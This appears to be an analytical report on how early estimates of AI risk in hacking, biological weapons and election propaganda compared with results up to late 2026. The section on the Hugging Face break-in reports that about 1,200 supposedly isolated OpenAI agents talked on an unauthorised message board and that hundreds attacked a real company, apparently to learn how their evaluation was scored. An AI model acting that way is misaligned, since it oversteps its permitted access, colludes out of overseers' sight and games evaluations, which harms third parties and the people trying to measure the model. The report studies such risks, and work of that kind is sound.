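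The Zero Energy range took five months to design, build and secure. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no route that its builders left open on purpose. AISI reported in December, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), that the two OpenAI models had found their own way through in every completed run. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), both models did "original and experimental security research", forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Newspapers quoted that run, but the model's medians were 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

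Three conditions make the result look more alarming than it would be for a real company. First, the network had automatic security controls, but nobody was watching it or responding to the intrusion. A human team might have noticed an attack that lasted 15 hours, and the test did not measure whether the models could have avoided detection. Second, the institute had switched off the safeguards that make the public version refuse or limit help with hacking. Third, a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended. The models had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting into the network, so the test measured movement inside a network better than breaking in from outside.

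Safeguards affect how many people can use the ability for harm, so it is right to remove them when measuring the ability itself. OpenAI gives approved security users a more permissive version, and a determined attacker might get around the restrictions on the public version. The lack of defenders and the extra access inflate the estimate of ability, but they can't explain why both Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed if all three started from the same position.

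Other features of the test may have made the result too low. The models had no internet access, and the institute did not try to find the limit of their abilities. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave an attacker less to search but also fewer ways in. According to Thesis9, even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The small number of runs matters less, because 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a success rate of at least about 74% under those conditions.

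When the results came out, AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer. It had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year, but they were still too low because the models changed faster than it expected. Its April assessment of Mythos Preview needed no correction because the institute had claimed only a minimum.

Irregular also tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The model solved none at the top level, called elite. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 14%, 15% and 17% on the first three levels. Both this test and Zero Energy found a large improvement between the two models, but the perfect score on Zero Energy did not show how much Astra still could not do. Astra also did worse on the medium challenges than on the hard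 ones, so human labels of difficulty can be a poor guide to what an AI system will find difficult.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, outsiders were able to compare the test results with a real attack. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how OpenAI scored the evaluation.

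OpenAI's High rating for cybersecurity already covered attacks of this kind. The company had given that rating, one level below Critical, to earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Its 2025 framework defines High to include automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can, for example, find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the company's first Critical rating, given to GPT-6 Astra in September. The July break-in at one company therefore did not prove that a High rating had been too low, whichever models took part.

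The ratings did not include the chance that agents would attack a company nobody had told them to attack. That chance depends on what the agents try to do and how well their developer contains them, and skill tests measure neither. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported. If the state is right, OpenAI could have estimated the chance of such an attack. However, the agents had been given hacking tasks, so the attack is a poor guide to how often agents doing ordinary office work would attack someone.

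Real targets can also be easier than test networks. GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out the same month, never got through Zero Energy. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, and that in most of the cases, including OpenAI's, the models used basic methods. A model that would fail against a hardened network could still break into a company that has left one password exposed. Hundreds of agents sharing what they learn may also be capable of things that a test of a single agent would miss.

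### The PHP flaws and the count of real attacks

In October 2026 many people expected AI to cause a wave of attacks across the web. PHP is a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. On 21 October its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had found in audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws had leaked early, and people feared that attackers would use AI to build working attacks before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

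By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, which shows that the flaws were usable. Nobody had reported mass attacks, as SC Media UK noted in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). Five days is a short time to judge by, but the first days were also the most dangerous, because the fewest sites had installed the fixes.

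The warning led people to patch flaws and close sites, which reduced the predicted harm, so the episode was not simply a false alarm. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been otherwise. AI also helped the defenders, who used it to find the flaws first. The ability to find flaws raises the danger only if attackers find and use them faster than others repair them.

In early November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents. Technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* that experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks that used such flaws. At that point, the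 number of flaws found would have been a very poor estimate of harm.

Three weeks later the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as finding that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers combined software built for security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In terms of Murray and colleagues' model, AI probably increased the number of attackers and attempts more than the chance of success against a well-defended target.

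The two November reports can both be right, because attacks on old weaknesses can multiply without any rise in the use of newly found ones. Delay may also have played a part. Companies need time to discover, investigate and report an intrusion, and more time to work out whether the attacker used AI, so counts for the latest weeks tend to be too low. In late September Martin wrote that there was no sign yet of a rise in attacks comparable with the rise in patches, but the NCSC later dated its increase from that month. It was therefore too early in September to conclude that the tests had exaggerated the danger.

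The tests of the strongest models had little to do with this first rise. Zero Energy measured what a restricted model could do to a hardened network with its safeguards removed, while the NCSC was seeing cheap models used against organisations that had neglected basic security. An early estimate of that kind of harm would have been more useful if it had covered what widely available models could do to ordinary, badly maintained systems, and how much an attempt cost. AISI's April result on a weakly defended network came closer to such an estimate than the December result.

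## Help with biological weapons: from the first studies of 2023 to the trials of 2026

Estimates of how much AI helps people make biological weapons have changed direction several times. A classroom exercise in 2023 suggested that chatbots would soon enable amateurs to cause pandemics, but two studies in early 2024 found that AI gave no statistically significant help. In 2025 models outscored expert virologists on a written test, and Anthropic tightened its safeguards. But that summer, novices in a laboratory trial did no better with AI than without it on the main measure. By late 2026 there was evidence that newer models give better advice than those in the trial, but not yet that they make novices more successful in a laboratory.

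The estimates changed partly because the models improved and partly because researchers kept measuring different things. A person has to do the laboratory work by hand, so uplift, meaning how much a model helps that person, matters more for biological weapons than for hacking, and what a model can do alone matters less. Uplift is also much harder to measure, and the most realistic tests need a laboratory.

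### The classroom exercise of 2023

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023) described a course exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training tested whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named four candidate pathogens and given advice on how to obtain them. Soice and colleagues concluded that once scientists had credibly identified a pathogen able to cause a pandemic, language models would make it accessible to many people, including some with little laboratory experience.

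The exercise had no comparison group, so it could not show how quickly students would have found the same information with a search engine. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which came out the same month, called it an open question whether chatbots taught dangerous biology better than search engines did, but gave reasons to expect that they eventually would. A chatbot can combine many sources, explain them at a beginner's level and mention things the beginner did not know to ask about.

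Nobody checked whether the students could have acted on the advice. The exercise showed that the chatbots could provide some hazardous facts and did not reliably refuse to do so. This is evidence about the chatbots' abilities and safeguards, but the conclusion was about uplift, which the exercise had not measured.

### Two small studies in 2024

In January 2024 OpenAI published a study that compared people using GPT-4 and the internet with people using the internet alone. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students with some training in biology, and randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4. Participants answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and graders marked the answers out of 10. Experts with GPT-4 scored higher on average than experts without it, by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness. For students, the differences were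 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift.

With so few participants, a non-significant result is weak evidence about whether there was an effect. If the experts' marks had a standard deviation of 2 points and each group had 25 people, the 95% confidence interval around a gain of 0.88 would run from about −0.3 to +2.0. That range includes both no help and a gain of two points out of ten, which most people would consider substantial. The study would have needed about 80 experts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.88. All four measured differences favoured GPT-4, which is weak evidence of some uplift, and weaker than four independent results would be, because accuracy and completeness were scored on the same answers.

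RAND's exercise, also published in January 2024, was smaller. Its 36 participants worked in teams that played terrorists planning a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two language models. Experts then judged how workable the plans were. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Each team produced only one plan, so there were far fewer plans to compare than participants.

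The RAND teams also used public models, which often refused to help, whereas OpenAI provided a research version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. RAND's study therefore came closer to measuring what a criminal could have gotten from the products of the time, and OpenAI's to measuring what the model could have contributed without safeguards. Both studies assessed only written plans. Anyone who read "no significant uplift" as "no uplift" would have estimated the risk as lower than the data supported, just as the classroom exercise had led people to estimate it as higher.

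### Models overtake virologists on a written test

The Virology Capabilities Test covers problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses, such as why an experiment has failed. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Tossing a coin for each statement would therefore give a correct answer at most 1 time in 16 on average. Expert virologists score about 22% on questions in their own specialties, even though they are allowed to look things up.

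In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists, according to METR (2026). Until then, companies could argue that the danger was low because models scored below experts. After this result they no longer could, but it did not show that the danger was high. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues, which virologists in a laboratory do all the time. The test also compared the model with experts answering the same questions, but the people who would gain most from AI are not experts.

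Despite the score, OpenAI's own assessment placed o3 below the company's High level for biology, the level at which its rules require stronger safeguards.

### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

Shortly before o3's result, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with good forecasting records how such a result would change the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3%. This figure covers any human-caused epidemic, whether or not AI plays a part, though people often mistake it for the risk from AI. The median expert thought the chance would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology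 Capabilities Test.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median respondent did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute then had teams of virologists take the test and found that o3 already matched the best team. The median forecast for this ability was therefore at least five years too late. Whether the experts also underestimated the risk depends on whether one accepts the 1.5% estimate.

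A consistent forecaster's overall risk is an average of the risk with the breakthrough and the risk without it. If *q* is the chance of the breakthrough by early 2026, the date in the question, and *r* is the risk if it does not happen, then

0.3% = *q* × 1.5% + (1 − *q*) × *r*

Because *r* cannot be negative, *q* can be at most 20%. (A group's medians might not follow this rule exactly.) Such a forecaster should have raised the overall risk fivefold on learning that the breakthrough had happened.

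A later survey suggests that people did not do this. Starting in August 2025, months after o3's result, the institute asked a different panel of 77 people about a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate of the probability was again 0.3%. The panels and definitions differ, and some respondents may not have known about o3. But people may also attach more meaning to a test before any machine has passed it, and o3's score may have seemed less important once no disaster had followed.

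The experts' answers on other scenarios also suggest treating the 1.5% with caution. Their median risk was slightly lower, at 1.25%, if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living flu virus, even though that would be a far more direct danger than a high mark in a written test. With 46 respondents, the difference may be noise. The experts may also have read the test result as a sign that AI would have many other abilities by then. In the flu scenario, they thought that safeguards on the models and compulsory checks on orders of synthetic DNA would bring the risk back down to 0.4%, so their forecast of harm depended about as much on policy as on what AI could do.

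### Two responses to uncertainty in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under what it calls AI Safety Level 3, with stricter protections than any of its earlier models had. These included filters to block help with biological weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic added them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require them, though it had not established that it was.

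In one trial, people with little biological training worked on plans for obtaining a biological weapon, with and without Anthropic's models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, call the uplift notable but say that earlier studies of this kind had extremely small samples, such as 8 to 10 people. In 2024, small samples had led readers to conclude that there was no uplift. Anthropic treated the same kind of uncertainty as a reason to prepare for the upper end of the range.

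OpenAI faced a harder version of the problem in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download and change. If a later study finds a danger, a company can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. The company also has to assume that some people will remove the downloaded model's safeguards and fine-tune it for harmful uses.

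OpenAI therefore tried this itself before the release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats. They used reinforcement learning and let the model browse the web. It still scored below o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety advisers reviewed the results and concluded that the model had not reached the High level. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored about as well.

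OpenAI's fine-tuning exercise is a much better guide to the worst case than a test of the unmodified model. Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments had shown that fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities that prompting misses, and few attackers could match OpenAI's equipment. The model's final capability mattered more for the decision than how far training had raised its scores.

That conclusion depends on the models used for comparison. If OpenAI had underestimated the risk from o3, scoring below o3 was less reassuring than it seemed. The comparison with other open models could hide a danger that grows a little with each release. The estimate also covered only the training methods of 2025, but people can keep improving a downloaded model for years.

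### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

From June to August 2025, a nonprofit called Active Site ran the largest trial so far of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with hardly any laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and the other 77 to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3 and Opus 4, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

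Participants came to the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that together imitate reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Nobody taught participants how to do the tasks. They received a goal for each one, had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

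Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions from biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), almost all of whom had expected a different result.

| Completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
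|---|---|---|
| Assumption in the trial's design | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, mainly because they overestimated how well beginners would do without AI. Experts may forget how hard they once found the basics. The superforecasters were nearly right about the internet group but expected AI to double the success rate.

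With only nine successes, the trial could not measure the size of the effect precisely. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with so few successes would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. It would have missed even a tripling about a quarter of the time. The sample was far larger than in the studies of 2024, but the tasks were so hard and successes so few that "no significant uplift" was again a weak finding.

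The partial results favour AI. In the cell task, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but the researchers compared several tasks in two sets of participants, which makes it more likely that one result would be significant by chance. They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the last one in assembling the DNA.

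Hong and colleagues also combined the data from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 86% probability that AI helps at all. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it deserves less weight than the main result. It is still the best single summary of the trial, because it uses far more of the data than a count of the nine people who finished.

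The trial makes the strongest reading of the classroom exercise hard to defend. If the chatbots of 2023 could have guided untrained people through such work, the much better models of 2025 should clearly have done so, especially with a stocked laboratory and no safety filters. The trial is weaker evidence about Anthropic's decision, which came nine months before the results were published. Opus 4 was among the models tested, but the interval still included an uplift of two and a half times, so the trial did not rule out a substantial effect.

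After their respondents learned the trial's results, Parry and colleagues asked them again about the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 who replied, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a modest change after such a surprise, but probably a reasonable one, because the trial covered only one route to harm, beginners doing laboratory work, and AI was only part of the risk. The respondents said they would raise their forecast to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it.

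### Why written tests and laboratory work disagree

Also in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a study of novices that found a very large uplift on tasks that were all done on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered difficult biology questions, alternating between access to several language models and access to only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical training, did longer tasks, usually one each, in one of the two conditions. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, above the experts' 22.2%. With AI, they also beat the experts on two of the other three tests that experts had taken.

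With AI, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly three and a half times. The study's headline figure, that they were 4.16 times as accurate, is strictly a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). Only ten people answered the written questions, so the result depends a good deal on who they were, and some participants already had experience in testing language models. But any error from the choice of participants would have to be enormous to explain the whole difference, and the gap between this study and the laboratory trial needs another explanation.

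The choice of comparison explains part of the difference. Both studies compared AI with the internet, which is much more useful for some tasks than others. Hard test questions are useful to researchers because a search does not easily answer them, and the novices who had only a search engine scored 5%, about what random guessing would have achieved on the shortest questions. Basic laboratory technique is easier to learn online because people have filmed it. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. One task in Zhang and colleagues' study also suggests that the comparison matters. Every participant received the key scientific paper for a long virology problem, and the uplift disappeared. Those without AI scored 58%, and those with it scored 53%.

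Written tests also use questions that an expert has put into precise terms, with everything the model needs to answer them. A beginner whose cells are dying has to notice the problem, describe it and judge whether the reply makes sense. Even in the computer study, the best model alone scored 49% on a test of molecular biology, while novices with access to such models scored 25%. In the laboratory, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have commented on one. Yet people who used the models more did no better in the cell task, so lack of effort cannot be the main reason for the gap between model and user.

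Many readers of the trial favoured a third explanation, tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing and cannot easily put into words. The results fit this explanation only partly. Growing cells depends heavily on such skill, and the trial's designers had expected it to be difficult, but more than half of the participants managed it and AI seemed to help. AI did not help with assembling DNA, although the first step, working out which of the supplied pieces fit together, can be done entirely on a computer.

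For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, read the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks. Many people in the AI group had ordered both right and wrong materials for the DNA task, then used the wrong ones. The trial had recorded that 56 of the 60 who ordered materials ordered the right ones, but by their last attempt only 29 were using the right materials and the right method. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate of the manual work was up to 41% (12 in 29), rather than the 21% (12 in 56) implied by the trial's count.

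If all 60 had started with a correct plan and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task, twice as many as did. This is an upper estimate, because the people who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able and would have done better in the lab anyway. The models had often given wrong advice on this puzzle, so the trial underestimated how much AI could help a beginner once it stopped making that mistake, though it correctly measured how much the AI of mid-2025 helped.

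SecureBio has argued elsewhere that people rely too much on inexperience as a protection. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) says that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial supports this view for single skills, but not the idea that beginners can easily combine them, since 144 of the 153 participants did not complete even the three core tasks. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and set each task separately, and an attacker would not have this help.

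### Newer models

By the end of 2026, models scored far higher than virologists on the written test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's latest model about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 21.6% for the experts. The model scored about the same on a revised version that is harder to pass with shortcuts, so shortcuts probably do not explain its high score. These scores exclude questions the model refused, so they measure its ability rather than the help an ordinary user would get.

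The score was only three points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, and the newer model did worse than earlier ones on two other biology tests. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many tasks in such tests no longer distinguish between models. They also found that the remaining hard tasks still do, and that recent models had made most of their gains on these.

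Models still find it much harder to plan a complete workflow than to answer questions about it. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether they could plan workflows for assembling DNA, the kind of task on which the novices' AI had failed. GPT-6 Astra scored 30.6%. It produced an acceptable laboratory protocol in 27% of attempts and solved 36 of the 50 protocol tasks at least once in ten tries. Most plans contained a mistake that an experienced biologist would have caught in a routine check, and the failures rarely came from missing knowledge.

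Extra attempts help less here than in hacking, where an agent can usually check its own work. If someone has ten plans for an experiment and only three are sound, they have to recognize those three or spend weeks testing the plans. An expert can often recognize them by reading, which may be why AI has tended to help trained people more in the planning studies. In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts' gain in accuracy was more than three times the students', but neither gain was statistically significant. In 2026, Anthropic had biologists with doctorates plan how to carry out dangerous work. Those with its models scored 0.64 on average, against 0.37 for those with only the internet. This difference was significant, but graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

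Rodriguez and colleagues expect a new trial to find more uplift. They report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled novices in 2025, and that they cope better with badly worded questions. The forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues were more sceptical. After seeing the first results, they predicted that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They may have overreacted to the result that had just surprised them. Their 2025 forecasts had been too high, but the earlier panel had expected the written-test result years later than it came, so these past errors don't give a simple rule for correcting the new forecasts.

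Repeating the first trial would settle more than further argument about it, but laboratory trials lag behind the models. METR, one of whose researchers helped to run Active Site's trial, says that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Companies released four new leading models while the participants were at work, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Estimates of laboratory uplift therefore describe models that many people have stopped using, and they will tend to be too low for current models as long as models keep improving. METR proposes running a trial about every six months to check what results on the quicker written tests mean. It also notes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the help that a determined person would get outside them.

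No trial has shown how much AI helps trained scientists with laboratory work, although they need the least help to become dangerous. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that the company blocked the conversations although no law required it to. Much legitimate work on diseases looks the same as preparation for misuse, so the five cases are not a count of attempted attacks.

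Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that nobody has yet carried out a biological attack with the help of AI. This does little to decide between the forecasts, because three years without a large human-caused epidemic would be likely under either. The chance would be 99.1% if the yearly risk were 0.3%, and 95.6% if it were 1.5%. Epidemiologists could correct their first figures for Ebola within weeks because patients kept dying or recovering. For an event this rare, decades could pass without one before anyone could tell which estimate was closer.

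## Machine-written propaganda: from GPT-2 to the 2026 elections

Early warnings about AI propaganda were right about what models would learn to do, but no one has yet measured the feared effect on elections. In 2019 OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2, partly because people might use it to produce misinformation, and in 2024 many officials feared that AI fakes would disrupt elections around the world. Researchers found no large effect in either case, and people who think early warnings about AI are exaggerated often cite propaganda as an example. Models did learn to write text that passes for human, however, and in experiments they now change people's opinions more than expert human persuaders do.

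### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Most AI researchers at the time published their models in full. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described academic language researchers' reaction as largely negative. They said the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity.

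OpenAI and its partners used the nine months to study the risk. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The average was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the next largest and 6.91 for the full model. Because the last increase was so small, OpenAI became more inclined to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute showed that fine-tuning could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

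OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, but did not consider it accurate enough to use alone. If such a detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one post in 100 were machine-written, only about one in six flagged posts would be machine-written.

When OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had seen no actual cases. It added that it could not know of every threat, and that misuse would become more likely as machine-written text became more reliable and coherent.

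Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, treat GPT-2 as an early case in a series of false alarms. Similar worries followed Meta's release of its LLaMA model in 2023 and the spread of AI image editing on phones in 2024. GPT-2 can also be seen as a low-stakes rehearsal. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

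The finding of no misuse is little help in choosing between these readings, because the public had only the smaller versions for most of the period it covered. It could not show what people would have done with the full model. The fear was probably too high as a forecast about GPT-2 itself, since Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no evidence by late 2024 of large-scale voter persuasion with any language model. But OpenAI had described a possible misuse without predicting how common it would be. In August 2019 OpenAI also wrote that the problems of large models would "grow, rather than diminish, over time".

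The staged release delayed researchers' access to the full model by up to nine months. It also offered less protection over time, because other developers released larger models before November. Later developers could not always do the same. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages in 2022, but the model leaked after 12 days.

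### What researchers counted in 2024

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk, and warned that AI was amplifying them. Tech Policy Press reported that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, compared AI deepfakes of politicians to "an atomic bomb". Neither warning included a number that could be checked against later counts. The Forum's ranking also covered all misinformation, including the large majority that people make without AI.

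WIRED magazine collected 78 cases of AI use in that year's elections, and Kapoor and Narayanan studied all of them. In 39, nobody meant to deceive. Candidates used AI to translate speeches, for example, and journalists in Venezuela used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. For each of the other 39, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what the same fake would have cost without AI, using actors or photo editors. None of their estimates exceeded a few hundred dollars.

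That comparison works for a single video but not for large volumes. At $200 each, 10,000 different fakes would cost $2 million without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that making misinformation was never the hard part. A propagandist still has to get people to see it, and most of those who believe it already agreed with its message.

The academic review *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) collected counts from several countries. The first row of the table comes from Meta, whose president of global affairs published it in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (Clegg, 2024).

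| Place | Material examined | Share involving AI |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's platforms, major elections | Fact-checked misinformation | under 1% |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Worldwide | 1,695 checks by the organisation Logically Facts | 1.35% |
| Bangladesh | Items checked by professional fact-checkers | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation that the News Literacy Project recorded | about 6% |

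Meta's percentage is lower partly because the company divided AI content about elections, politics and social topics by all fact-checked misinformation, whatever the subject. If only half of that misinformation concerned those topics, AI's share of the misinformation about them could have been almost 2%. That would still be small, and the other counts came from people with no stake in Meta's reputation.

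### What the counts could miss

All these counts cover fake pictures, voices and videos better than machine-written text. A fact-checker can show that a written claim is false but usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it. GPT-2's critics and defenders had argued about text, so counts of deepfakes don't directly test what people feared in 2019. Rappler reported that Clegg acknowledged Meta's detection was imperfect even for images, partly because people can tamper with the watermarks it relies on.

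Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta spent months building an archive of cases for *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* (2025). Despite help from the American Association of Political Consultants, they collected only 71. Few consultants sent in examples, perhaps because voters dislike the use of AI. Meta and Google labelled AI-made political advertisements but left the label out of their downloadable data, so research assistants had to look through the advertisements one by one. Brennen and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether 2024 was an AI election.

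Simon and Altay answer that if AI had swayed voters on a large scale, it would have left traces even in poor data, such as election results that differed widely from the polls. They think the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones. This seems right, but polls often miss by two or three points, so they could not reveal a one-point shift, which can decide a close election.

A 2026 case shows how well machine-written text can escape notice. In October, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false stories for them, which real news outlets published (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). OpenAI could investigate because the operatives had used its service. If they had run an open model on their own computers, OpenAI would have had no records of their activity,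 and the stories might never have been counted. However, nobody has shown that the stories changed many readers' minds.

### Measuring persuasion

In experiments, researchers don't have to find propaganda in the wild, because they know who talked to an AI system and can ask what those people thought before and after. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position on one of 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. The effect is the difference in agreement between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

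The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most persuasive model without special training and moved opinions by 11.8 points. Hackenburg and colleagues then compared possible sources of persuasive power.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more training compute | 1.6 points |
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.5 points |
| A second model picking the most persuasive reply, open models | 2.3 points |
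| The same, commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Adapting arguments to the individual | 0.4 points |

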